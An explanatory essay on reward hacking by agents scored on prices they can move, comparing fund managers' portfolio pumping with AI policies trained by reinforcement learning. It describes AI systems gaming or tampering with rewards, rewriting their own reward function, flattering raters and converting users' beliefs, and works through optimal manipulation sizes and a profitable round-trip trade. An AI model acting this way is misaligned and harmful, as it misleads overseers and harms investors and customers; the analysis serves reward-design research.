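# Rewarding agents on prices and valuations they can influence

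## What it means to be scored on a number you can move

An agent is a person, firm or AI system that chooses actions and receives a score for the results. The score is the number that somebody measures and rewards. It usually stands in for the intended value, which is harder to measure. For example, investors in a fund want lasting gains, but the figure they can look up is last quarter's return. A reward function is the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, such as a bonus clause in a manager's contract or the code that grades an AI system during training.

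In some jobs the agent's own actions move the score. A fund manager who buys a share pushes its price up a little, and that price feeds into the fund's return. The manager of a book of private loans may earn a bonus based on their own estimate of what the loans are worth. An AI system that trades or values assets for its owner would be in the same position. *Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) presented evidence that US fund managers used last-minute purchases of stocks they already held to raise quarter-end prices. This practice is called portfolio pumping, and it is a form of marking the close, which means trading near the end of a session to influence the closing price. AI researchers would recognise it as reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that does not serve the intended goal.

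### From a closing price to a bonus

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys shares or other assets with it. The fund has to price everything it owns, generally at least once every business day, to tell investors what their stakes are worth. The price or estimate it records for an asset on a given date is called the asset's mark.

The mark for a share listed on an exchange is easy to find. Funds typically use the most recent closing price from the exchange where the share mainly trades, according to the Independent Directors Council's *Frequently Asked Questions About Mutual Fund Share Pricing*. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives an example from when US share prices were quoted in fractions. If IBM's last trade of the year is at 172½, a fund with 1,000 IBM shares records them at $172,500, even if IBM soon trades at 172.

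Many assets have no such price. The SEC, the US securities regulator, generally requires funds to use market values where quotations are readily available, and otherwise a fair value that the fund's board determines in good faith. A fair value is an accounting estimate of the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale. As the SEC's 2021 valuation rule in the Federal Register (2021) explains, US fund law uses "fair value" only for assets without a readily available quotation, while the accounting standard ASC Topic 820 uses it for any asset, quoted or not.

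A fund's net asset value is the total of its marks minus its debts. Funds usually state it per share, which ICI (2025), the US fund industry's trade association, defines as that total divided by the number of fund shares outstanding. Investors who leave the fund receive the next net asset value it computes. Carhart and colleagues point out that a stock's last trade of the day, which may have been small, sets the mark for every share of that stock the fund owns, even though the fund probably could not sell all its holdings at those closing prices.

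A quarterly return compares the net asset value on two dates. Leaving aside dividends and other payouts, the calculation uses only the closing prices on those two dates, out of sixty-odd days of trading.

Much of a manager's pay depends on that return. In *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, Ma, Tang and Gomez (2018) examined the pay disclosures of more than 4,500 US funds from 2006 to 2011. At 79 percent of these funds, the manager's bonus depended explicitly on investment performance, measured over periods that ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. Among funds that published figures, about 70 percent set the maximum bonus at or above the base salary. The advisory firm that employs the manager mostly earns a percentage of the assets it manages, so it also gains when good returns attract new investors.

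Investors and employers often compare returns with a benchmark, a published price or rate used in contracts or performance measures. SEC rules, for instance, require a fund's annual report to chart a $10,000 investment in the fund over ten years next to the same sum in a broad market index.

### A push of ten cents

Price impact is the part of a price change that an agent's own trades cause, with buying pushing the price up and selling pushing it down. For large orders it follows a square-root law, which researchers have found in thousands of traded instruments: an order of size Q moves the price by an amount proportional to σ√(Q/V), where V is the market's trading volume and σ is the share's usual volatility. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far. The law holds even for Apple, the most liquid US share, in the order data behind *Empirical Confirmation of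 the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), so heavy trading alone does not make a price immovable. Impact also fades over time. In Tokyo Stock Exchange data, the effect of each small order shrinks with the inverse square root of time, according to *The "double" square-root law* (2025). There is still no consensus on why the square-root law of impact holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes.

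Suppose a fund holds some cash and one million shares of a company, priced at $20 each. Every 100,000 shares it buys raises the price by 10 cents until the next day, when the effect disappears. Real price impact isn't linear and fades more gradually, but this simplified version is enough to show the problem.

On the last afternoon of the quarter, the manager buys 100,000 shares, and the price closes at $20.10. The million shares the fund already owned are now valued at $20.1 million instead of $20 million, a gain of 0.5%, or 50 basis points. The next day the price is back at $20. The fund is worth slightly less than if the manager hadn't bought the new shares, because it paid more than $20 for them.

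The last trade took place at $20.10 and the fund copied the figure correctly, so an audit would find that it matches the exchange's records. But the figure is no longer evidence of what investors wanted to know. A rise in price is ordinarily some sign that a company is worth more, because people who thought so had to buy to cause it. If this manager would have bought the 100,000 shares whether or not the company's prospects were improving, though, the extra 10 cents appears in both cases, and an investor who sees it can't tell which case is real. Someone who knew the exact size of the push could subtract it, but the investor sees only the final price of $20.10.

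Computer scientists describe the same gap with two reward functions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) separates the implemented reward function, which a program applies, from the intended one, which the designer had in mind. Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts both changes to the reward function and changes to its inputs as tampering. The manager in the example changed only an input.

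### How training strengthens whatever raised the score

A human manager can work this out in advance, but a learning system does not need to. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more reward. Its policy determines how it acts. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the available actions for every state the agent may be in. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns probabilities to possible replies to a prompt.

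Training shifts those probabilities. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the program lets the policy act for an episode, adds up the reward, and then moves the policy's internal settings θ in the direction

G × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and G is the total reward. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), gives the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely. Multiplying by G makes the step large after a high reward and small after a low one, and reverses its direction after a negative one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes this as making good sampled actions more likely and bad ones less likely, where "good" means only that a high reward followed.

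Suppose a policy runs the example fund. On the last afternoon of each quarter, it either buys 100,000 shares or does nothing. Its reward is that afternoon's percentage gain in the marks of the shares it already held, which is 0.5 if it buys and 0 if it does nothing. The policy has a single setting, θ, and buys with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), starting at even odds. With a step size of 1, each purchase adds 0.5 × (1 − p) to θ. The first purchase raises the probability of buying from 50 to 56 percent, the second raises it to 62 percent, and after ten purchases it is above 80 percent. When the policy does nothing, θ stays the same because the update is multiplied by a reward of zero.

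That calculation doesn't include the reason the price rose. It also leaves out the next day's fall, since the reward stops at the close. Policy gradients work even when the reward is a black box, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, so the policy can learn to push up a share price without any model of price impact. Policy gradients are also noisy. One total may reinforce many actions in the same episode, so a quarter that went well for unrelated reasons would also strengthen late buying if the policy happened to do some.

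Much recent training of language models relies on tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, such as mathematics and code. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), these rewards are reliable and the policy cannot directly manipulate them. As long as the model cannot tamper with the checker, it cannot get a wrong sum marked correct. An agent scored on a closing price can influence its score, because its own orders help determine that price.

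### How far the comparison with fund managers goes

Prices are useful to designers of AI agents mainly because they leave records. A fund's net asset value is published every business day. If buying at the close pushes it up, the effect often wears off by the next business day, so the two values can be compared. In Carhart and colleagues' data, funds beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on the last day of a quarter and lagged it the day after, and the size of that swing is an estimate of the distortion. By contrast, when a chatbot earns high ratings by flattering its users, nobody publishes the ratings it would have earned otherwise.

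You can't tell from a price reversal why somebody traded. Carhart and colleagues cite earlier work by Harris and Gurel, who found that the prices of shares joining the S&P 500 jumped more than 3 percent on the announcement and fell all the way back within two weeks. The usual explanation is that index funds had to buy the shares, rather than manipulation. Some scores also never reverse. A fair-value estimate may have no next-day price to correct it, so an error can last until someone sells the asset.

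The comparison is weakest on what holds people back. US regulators consider marking up illegal, but Knowledge at Wharton notes that it is hard to prove because the trading itself is lawful and only the intention to overvalue is illegal. The SEC nevertheless censured ABN Amro and Oechsle International Advisors in what it called its first major enforcement action over the practice, according to Financial Planning's *SEC Censures Two Advisors For Portfolio Pumping*. Colleagues also seem to restrain managers. Patel and Sarkissian (2021), in *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure*, found 45 percent less year-end inflation at funds run by teams than at funds run by one person, and attributed the difference to peer effects. Rival traders may also sell into a pumped price, and clients who notice may leave.

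A policy in training may face none of these checks. A simulated market has no regulator or colleagues unless the designer builds them, and it may have no rivals. The policy also gets far more practice. A manager passes four quarter-ends a year, while a fast simulator can run through thousands in an afternoon. The percentages in the fund studies measure how much people pumped with those checks in place, so they are a poor guide to how often an unchecked policy would. Once the system trades real money, its owner is subject to the law, but a legal test that depends on intention is hard to apply to a trained policy.

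Managers also know what their bonus depends on, whereas a trained policy may only have a habit that the score happened to strengthen. AI researchers use the term "reward seeker" for a model that has come to care about whatever produces its reward rather than about the task, and the evidence that training creates such models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the open model Olmo 3 to repeat a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and did not find the effect they had reported. The distinction matters because a reward seeker in a new market would look for new ways to raise its score, while a policy with a habit of late buying might just keep buying late. But the habit can spread without any such motive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and it can be applied to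 late buying.

A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can measure how much its final orders moved the closing price by rerunning the day without them and comparing the two closes. The result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of price impact. A regulator such as the SEC can't do the same for a manager's orders on the last day of December, because it can't rerun a real market.

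## How to find the routes by which an agent can reach its score

The example fund holds one share, so it is easy to see how a late purchase affects the manager's bonus. Real scores have more parts. A fund's return can depend on exchange prices, estimates for assets that rarely trade, and an administrator's software, and an agent may be able to influence several of these at once. A designer should therefore start by diagramming how the score is produced and marking every link the agent can reach. The designer can then consider whether the agent would gain by using any of them.

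It's easiest to start from the reward and work backwards. In the example, that means going from the bonus to the closing price, and then to whatever moves that price, including the manager's own orders. The drawing is finished when every chain ends in something the agent can do or something it can't affect.

### Drawing the score as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a formal version of this drawing. It consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamonds are utility nodes, the quantities the agent tries to maximise. Circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can cause a change in another, while an arrow into a square only means that the agent can see something before it decides. The example fund needs three chains:

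- late order → closing price → mark → quarterly return → bonus
- company news → closing price
- late order → trading volume

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that an agent can have an incentive to control a node in such a diagram only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that node, to a utility. The closing price, the mark and the return all lie on such a path. Company news affects the bonus, but no arrow runs from the order to the news, so the manager can't use it to raise the bonus. Trading volume goes up when the manager buys, but the bonus doesn't depend on volume, so the increase is a side effect that the manager has no reason to seek.

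The name for what the test detects is an instrumental control incentive. One exists on a node X when, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the score. U(X_d) is the score the same policy would get if X took the value it would have had under another decision d, while the policy's other effects stayed the same. In the fund example, buying scores highest, at 0.5 percent. If the closing price were what it would have been without the order, and nothing else changed, the score would be zero. The two scores differ, so the manager has an incentive to control the closing price.

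A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, while the absence of a path rules it out. The arrow from the order to the price would look the same if 100,000 shares moved the price by a thousandth of a cent. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws them must already know the causal structure. A forgotten arrow is dangerous because it looks the same as a link that doesn't exist. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow and remove it later if measurements show no effect. An agent that trades all quarter makes many decisions, but the designer can treat its choice of policy as a single decision.

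Some paths to the score are harmless. Suppose the agent can commission research before it trades. If the research affects the score only through the agent's own later trades, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on reward tampering, and that is usually what the designer wants. But if the agent also publishes the research, other investors may read it and buy. This creates a second path, through the price rather than the agent's trades, so a favorable report can raise the score even if the agent learns nothing from it.

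### Four routes to a score

The links an agent can influence fall into four groups. It can move a market price used to calculate the score, as the example manager does. It can choose an estimate, as the manager of private loans does when no market price exists. It can supply false inputs to the scoring rule, for instance by reporting a trade that never happened. Or it can change the rule, the date on which the rule applies, or the person or model that grades the agent.

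Feeding in false information and changing the rule correspond closely to the two kinds of tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe. Reward function tampering concerns the rule. A designer relies on certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the code alone, to keep the rule in use close to the intended one. The agent tampers when it makes one of those conditions fail. In their example, an agent in a grid world should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine what the agent earns for diamonds and for rocks, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. Reward function tampering also includes interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function, for example by influencing a human grader.

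*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function in under one percent of unfamiliar cases.

In reward-input tampering, the agent corrupts the observations that the reward rule uses, without changing the rule itself. In another version of the grid world, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A change counts as tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between the world and the observation outside the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but it isn't tampering.

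### Why a pushed price is hard to classify

Moving a price doesn't fit either definition well, because the higher price is real and the fund records it correctly. In that respect, late buying looks more like a case described by DeepMind (2020), in which a robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. The height reading was accurate, but it no longer showed that the blocks were stacked.

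A price also measures a company's worth, so it seems fair to call it input tampering when a manager buys shares at the close to lift the price. But every trade moves the price a little, and nobody wrote down how much movement the designer intended to allow.

Under the formal definitions, whether late buying counts as manipulation depends on what the designer chose to include in the state of the world. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing that state. If the state includes the share's price, late buying is task-focused, because it changes the price and the exchange then reports the new price accurately. If the state includes only the company's real worth, the same order is manipulation.

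An agent can also raise its score through the estimates it makes. Africa and Ting study a language model that writes an answer and then a grade for it, with the grade used as the reward, so the model picks its own reward. A manager who values a loan has nearly as much freedom, but their number needn't be false. Suppose honest valuers could put a loan anywhere between 94 and 98 percent of its face value. A manager who always picks 98 at quarter-end stays within that range, but the choice depends on the bonus rather than the borrower. An auditor who checks each estimate separately would find nothing wrong.

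### What researchers mean by hacking, tampering and wireheading

Researchers have no agreed terms for these routes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking by its result, which is poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. By that definition, all four routes are reward hacking whenever investors end up worse off. Other authors define their terms by the method the agent uses, but differ on which methods each term covers.

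The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process and treat it as one part of reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses both "wireheading" and "reward tampering" to mean direct manipulation of the reward channel. Everitt and colleagues mention wireheading mainly in connection with changes to the reward program or its output. They exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later call input tampering a variety of gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward tampering as a near-synonym of reward hacking, but then places it inside one of its four types of reward hacking, alongside rewriting tests.

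Some of the disagreement is about remedies. Africa and Ting say that a poor measure needs a better specification, whereas wireheading needs a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed rewards, which need rewriting, from loosely constrained environments, which need repairs, but concedes that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". For example, a designer could block late buying with either remedy, by rewriting the reward to ignore the last hour's prices or by stopping the agent from trading in that hour.

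Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that wireheading is not a natural category. In his example, an AI is rewarded when a human presses a button to approve its behaviour, and it tricks the human into pressing the button. That sounds like clear wireheading, but the same software and behaviour would be exactly what the designers hoped for if the human were a meddlesome inspector they wanted out of the way.

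Armstrong is right that whether something counts as tampering depends on what the designer wants, but the path from the agent's action to its score does not. An order that lifts a closing price has the same effect whether or not we call it tampering. For someone fixing a score, recording which link the agent touched and what the designer wanted from that link is more useful than arguing about the label.

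### Telling wanted influence from unwanted influence

A score is only useful as a reward if the agent can affect it, so a path from the agent to the score isn't a fault in itself. Improving a company also raises its share price. If an investor persuades the company in the example to close a loss-making factory, and this makes each share worth 10 cents more, the fund's marks rise by 50 basis points, just as they did after the late purchase.

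Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a way to separate the two. They ask what would have happened to the true target, Y, if people had not adapted to the scoring rule:

I = E[Y after adapting] − E[Y]

If I is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. With Y as the company's worth per share, I is 10 cents for the factory and zero for the late purchase. The paper's example is a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. Extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better engineers and gaming if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, but the employer sees the same applications in both cases.

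Miller and colleagues show that a score based only on a symptom of the target can still lead an agent to improve the target, if changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom alone. A share price is mostly a symptom of how a company is doing, so whether it works as a score depends on whether the agent finds it easier to help the company or to push the price. Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must have solved a causal inference problem.

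In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, because influencing it on purpose may be illegal market manipulation. They propose rewarding an agent only for effects that don't pass through delicate state.

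How well that would work depends on the agent's job. An ordinary stock picker should earn returns by choosing what to hold, taking prices as given:

- wanted: order → holdings → return
- unwanted: order → closing price → return

A designer can remove the unwanted path here and lose nothing. For an investor who tries to improve companies, or for a chief executive, the wanted path also runs through the price:

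- wanted: advice → company's profits → closing price → return
- unwanted: order → closing price → return

Ignoring every effect on the price would then discard the part of the change that came from improvement in the company along with the part that came from the agent's orders. The designer has to separate the two, which takes an estimate of the orders' price impact.

An agent can still influence a price after its incentive to do so is removed. A large fund moves prices whenever it trades, whatever its managers earn. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They note that proving this for a real system is an open problem.

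### When the agent changes its judges

Sometimes the score is the opinion of a person whom the agent can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same act can earn a different reward later.

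In one example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure earns −100. It also turns him into a believer, and every exposure after that earns +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and plans more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. Bob ends up satisfied, and his ratings accurately reflect what he now thinks, which makes this harder to detect than a fake trade record.

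To say that an agent influenced someone, we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way the person's views would have developed if the agent had done nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's views develop differently from that baseline. The definition is useful, but doing nothing isn't always neutral, since a customer who gets no reply from a support desk will also change their opinion of the company.

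The obvious fix is to let one version of the person judge. Judging by Bob's original views would protect him from the conspiracy theories, but if he already believed them when the designer recorded his preferences, the system would be rewarded for keeping him that way. Letting the final Bob judge is worse, because it puts no limit on how the system may change him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles this second option, because people compare replies after reading them, when a reply may already have flattered or misled them. They compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

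Banning all influence would be a mistake, because teaching and therapy exist to change people. For such cases, Carroll and colleagues offer a strict standard under which every version of the person, before and after the influence, should prefer the agent's policy to inaction. Teaching a pupil to read might meet this standard, but Bob's case doesn't, because his original self objects. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which version of a person should count, and Carroll and colleagues show that attaching a different story to the same numbers can make the influence look welcome.

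### Two completed examples

Suppose an AI portfolio manager is rewarded for its quarterly returns relative to a benchmark. It trades listed shares, proposes fair values for a few private loans, and sends its records to an outside administrator, whose software calculates the return. It can't edit that software, but it can message the committee that chooses the benchmark.

| Route | Link the agent can touch | Unwanted use | Wanted use |
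|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a price | Orders near the close; published research | Buys more of what it already holds, or talks it up, to raise the marks | Buys shares it expects to do well and trades when costs are low |
| Choosing an estimate | Proposed values for the loans | Picks the top of the defensible range every quarter-end | Changes a value when the borrower's prospects change |
| Feeding false information | Trade records and borrower data | Leaves out a missed loan payment | Corrects an error even when that lowers the return |
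| Changing the rule, date or grader | Messages to the committee; no path to the software | Argues for a benchmark that is easy to beat | Reports that the benchmark no longer matches the fund's holdings |

The same method works without a market. For example, a support agent's score might be its average customer rating, from one to five stars. The agent answers questions, grants small refunds and closes tickets, and closing a ticket sends the customer a survey. If the customer doesn't respond, the system uses the agent's estimate of how satisfied they were. The rating corresponds to the price, because it is a real opinion that the agent can influence. Flattery belongs in the last row, because it works by changing the customer's state of mind when they give the rating.

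| Route | Link the agent can touch | Unwanted use | Wanted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a rating | Refunds and the help it gives | Hands out refunds the company doesn't owe in return for five stars | Solves the customer's problem |
| Choosing an estimate | Estimated satisfaction of customers who don't respond | Enters five stars for all of them | Enters a low figure when the problem is still open |
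| Feeding false information | The log that decides who gets a survey | Records an angry customer as a wrong number, so no survey goes out | Records real wrong numbers |
| Changing the rule, date or grader | The moment the ticket closes; the customer's mood and expectations | Closes the ticket after promising a repair but before the customer can test it; flatters the customer or persuades them that a fault is normal | Waits until the repair works; explains what the product can really do |

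## How to work out when moving the score pays

A causal diagram can show that a late order affects the manager's bonus, but not whether the order is worth placing or how big it should be. To work that out, we compare what the order adds to this quarter's score with what it takes away from the next one.

### How many shares to buy

Suppose a fund holds Q shares and its manager buys q more just before the close. Each share bought raises the price by L dollars, and the whole rise disappears the next day. In the example fund, Q is one million and L is one millionth of a dollar.

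The price closes Lq higher, which adds Lq to the mark of every share the fund already held. The new shares also show a gain. The price climbed steadily while the manager was buying, so on average they paid only half of the rise, and each new share closes Lq/2 above what it cost. Measured in dollars, this quarter's score goes up by

Lq × Q + (Lq/2) × q = Lq(Q + q/2)

The next day the price falls by Lq, and the fund now has Q + q shares, so the next quarter's score goes down by

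Lq(Q + q)

The fall is larger than the rise by Lq²/2. This difference is the fund's true loss, and it equals the total the manager overpaid, which averages Lq/2 on each of the q shares.

Now suppose the manager treats a dollar of next quarter's score as worth only d dollars of this quarter's, where d is between 0 and 1. To them, the order is worth

Lq(Q + q/2) − d × Lq(Q + q) = L[(1 − d)Qq − (d − ½)q²]

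If d is above one half, this value rises with q, peaks and then falls. Setting its slope to zero gives the best order:

q = Q(1 − d)/(2d − 1)

If d is one half or less, the value never stops rising, so the manager would buy without limit.

At d = 0.9, the manager of the example fund buys 125,000 shares and the price closes at $20.125. This quarter's score gains $132,812.50, the next one loses $140,625, and the fund is $7,812.50 poorer. The manager stops there because one more share would raise this quarter's score by about $1.125 and lower the next one by about $1.25, which the manager counts as 0.9 × $1.25 = $1.125.

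The best order grows quickly as d falls:

| Weight on next quarter, d | Shares bought | This quarter's score | Next quarter's score | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10,204 | +$10,256 | −$10,308 | $52 |
| 0.9 | 125,000 | +$132,812.50 | −$140,625 | $7,812.50 |
| 0.7 | 750,000 | +$1,031,250 | −$1,312,500 | $281,250 |
| 0.6 | 2,000,000 | +$4,000,000 | −$6,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
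| 0.5 or less | no limit | | | |

### The boundary between periods

Over the two quarters together, the order always loses money. The manager gains only because the rise and the fall land on different sides of a reporting date. We can see this by rewriting their objective as

(1 − d) × this quarter's score + d × the fund's true result

When d = 1, the score reflects only the true result, so the manager does best by placing no order. The manager also has no reason to push up the price in the middle of a quarter, because the rise and the fall would count in the same score.

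The time between reporting dates can matter as much as how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. Reinforcement learning programs often discount by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.99 per trading day, an agent scored daily has a d of 0.99 and buys 10,204 shares, though it could do this every day. If the program scores the same agent quarterly, the penalty for the reversal arrives about 63 trading days after the reward, so d is 0.99^63, or about 0.53, and the agent would buy 7.6 million shares. If training ends at the close, as it did for the simple policy that learned to buy late, d is zero.

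*Marking to Market, Trading Activity and Mutual Fund Performance* (Bhattacharyya and Nanda, 2005) models a human fund manager who puts some weight on the fund's current net asset value and the rest on what its assets finally pay. The manager's reasons to care about the current value include fees, new money, and investors who will cash out at that value. A manager acting for those investors would have a reason to raise it even without a bonus.

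The boost is hard to keep up. *Smart fund managers?* (Bernhardt and Davies, 2009) models the price impact as short-lived, so every later quarter starts with a deficit. Suppose the example manager sells the 125,000 extra shares during the next quarter and then repeats the purchase at its end. Even if selling them costs nothing, the second quarter shows −$140,625 + $132,812.50, a loss of $7,812.50 compared with an honest manager. Without the repeat purchase, the loss would be $140,625.

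### Limited cash and illiquid shares

The order for 125,000 shares costs about $2.5 million. With only $1 million in cash, the manager could buy about 49,900 shares. That is 40 percent of the order, but it brings 64 percent of the benefit as the manager counts it, because the first shares bought add the most. A cash limit therefore limits how much the manager can distort the price, but leaves most of the incentive to do so. The manager could also raise cash by selling other holdings, but this would lower their marks, so the best ones to sell are those the fund owns little of or that trade heavily.

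L doesn't appear in the formula for the best order because doubling L doubles both the benefit and the cost of each extra share. In Bhattacharyya and Nanda's model, too, the extra buying depends on how much the manager holds and how much they care about the short term, not on how easily the price moves.

But L does determine how much the manager can gain. At d = 0.9, the manager values the example order at $6,250. In a share whose price is a hundred times harder to move, the same order would be worth $62.50, and brokerage fees could easily exceed that. A manager short of cash would also choose thinly traded shares in which they already have a large holding, because each dollar spent there adds most to the marks. In *Portfolio pumping*, Gallagher, Gardner and Swan (2009) found this pattern in managers' daily trades. On the last day of a quarter, active managers tended to buy illiquid shares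 that already made up a larger proportion of their portfolio than of their benchmark.

The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how far a purchase moves a real share's price. Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024), in *Ponzi Funds*, describe an exchange-traded fund whose positions were 20 times the daily trading volume of the shares it held. Enlarging those positions by 1 percent therefore meant buying a fifth of a day's volume. If the shares' daily volatility was 2 percent and the law's multiplier is one, the law gives a price rise of about 2% × √0.2, or 0.9 percent. Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* estimates the multiplier for Apple at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, which would reduce the rise to about 0.6 or 0.3 percent. With any of these multipliers, a fund with such large positions can noticeably move the valuation of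 its own holdings by adding 1 percent to them. Van der Beck and colleagues propose that funds report the average size of their positions relative to daily volume.

### How the manager pays for the shares

The result that a manager might buy without limit depends on buying gradually. Shares bought early in the afternoon close above their cost, which adds to the score. In Bhattacharyya and Nanda's model all orders fill at one price, as they do in a closing auction, so the new shares show no gain at the close. The best order becomes

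q = Q(1 − d)/(2d)

which is finite for any d above zero. For the example fund at d = 0.9, it is 55,556 shares.

The best order also depends on the shape of the impact curve. If impact follows the square root of the order's size and the manager buys gradually, the best order is Q(1 − d)/(3d − 1), or 58,824 shares at d = 0.9. If buying 100,000 shares would still raise the price by 10 cents, this order raises it by 7.7 cents, adds about $78,200 to this quarter's score, and loses the fund about $3,000. The manager buys less than half as many shares as under linear impact but gets well over half of the boost, because a square-root curve is steepest at the start.

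### Other holders and a market that expects the buying

When several funds hold the same share, each manager counts only the gain on their own fund's holding but pays a price that everyone's buying has raised. With gradual buying and linear impact, N equal funds that don't coordinate together buy 2/(N + 1) times as much as a single fund with the same total holding. If the example fund's million shares were split between two funds, they would buy 83,333 in total instead of 125,000, and ten funds would buy 22,727. But if a second fund holds another million shares, the two together buy 166,667 and the price rises further than with one fund.

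So far, the market has been naive. In a second version of Bhattacharyya and Nanda's model, the traders who set prices know that the manager has a reason to buy, so an order of the size they expect doesn't move the price. The manager buys more as a result. Suppose everyone knows what the example fund holds and the manager has no private information about the company. At d = 0.9, traders expect an order for 111,111 shares. If the manager places it, the price stays at $20. If not, traders take the missing order as bad news and the price drops to about $19.89. The manager therefore buys twice as many shares as in a naive market with a single price, only to keep the mark where it was.

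Splitting the holding among more funds doesn't help in this version. The expected buying no longer raises the share price, so the total stays at 111,111 however many funds there are.

In *Portfolio Pumping, Trading Activity and Fund Performance* (2013), Bhattacharyya and Nanda conclude that paying a fund manager on net asset value may still be the best choice, even though pumping hurts the fund's long-term performance.

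### When the push lasts

Van der Beck and colleagues estimate that only about half of the impact of exchange-traded funds' daily purchases reverses within five to ten days. To allow for a slow reversal, replace d in the formula for gradual buying with

D = d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …

where r₁ is the fraction of the push that reverses in the next quarter, d₁ is the weight the manager gives that quarter, and so on. If half of the push reverses in the next quarter and half in the one after, with weights of 0.9 and 0.81, D is 0.855. The best order rises from 125,000 shares to about 204,000.

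If half of the push never reverses, D is only 0.45 and the manager would buy without limit. Even a perfectly patient manager, with d = 1, would have a D of 0.5 and no reason to stop. But much of this gain exists only as a mark. To turn it into cash, the fund has to sell its shares, which pushes the price back down. Economists have studied in detail whether any gain is left after the sale.

### Making money from a round trip

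In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) define a round trip as a series of trades that leaves the trader with as many shares as they started with. A price manipulation is a round trip with a positive expected profit. The trader has no private information about the company and can profit only from how their own trades move the price.

Huberman and Stanzl separate the temporary part of price impact, which affects only the price of the current trade, from the permanent part, which carries over to later prices. They proved that if the permanent part doesn't change over time, it must be linear to rule out profitable round trips. This means an order for ten shares must move later prices ten times as far as an order for one, and a sale must move them as far as a purchase of the same size. The temporary part can take many other shapes.

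The proof varies the size of the orders. Suppose an order for n lots of 100,000 shares permanently moves the price of the example share by 10 cents × √n, and every order fills at the new price. A trader buys nine lots one at a time. Each purchase adds 10 cents, so they pay $20.10, then $20.20 and so on up to $20.90, an average of $20.50. Then they sell all nine lots in a single order. The price falls by only 30 cents, because √9 is 3, and they receive $20.60 a share. The profit is 10 cents on 900,000 shares, or $90,000.

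With linear impact, the same sale would push the price back to $20 and the trader would lose $450,000. Selling one lot at a time would reduce the loss to $90,000. A linear curve gives the same total price movement however the trader divides the order, so the trader cannot profit by splitting it.

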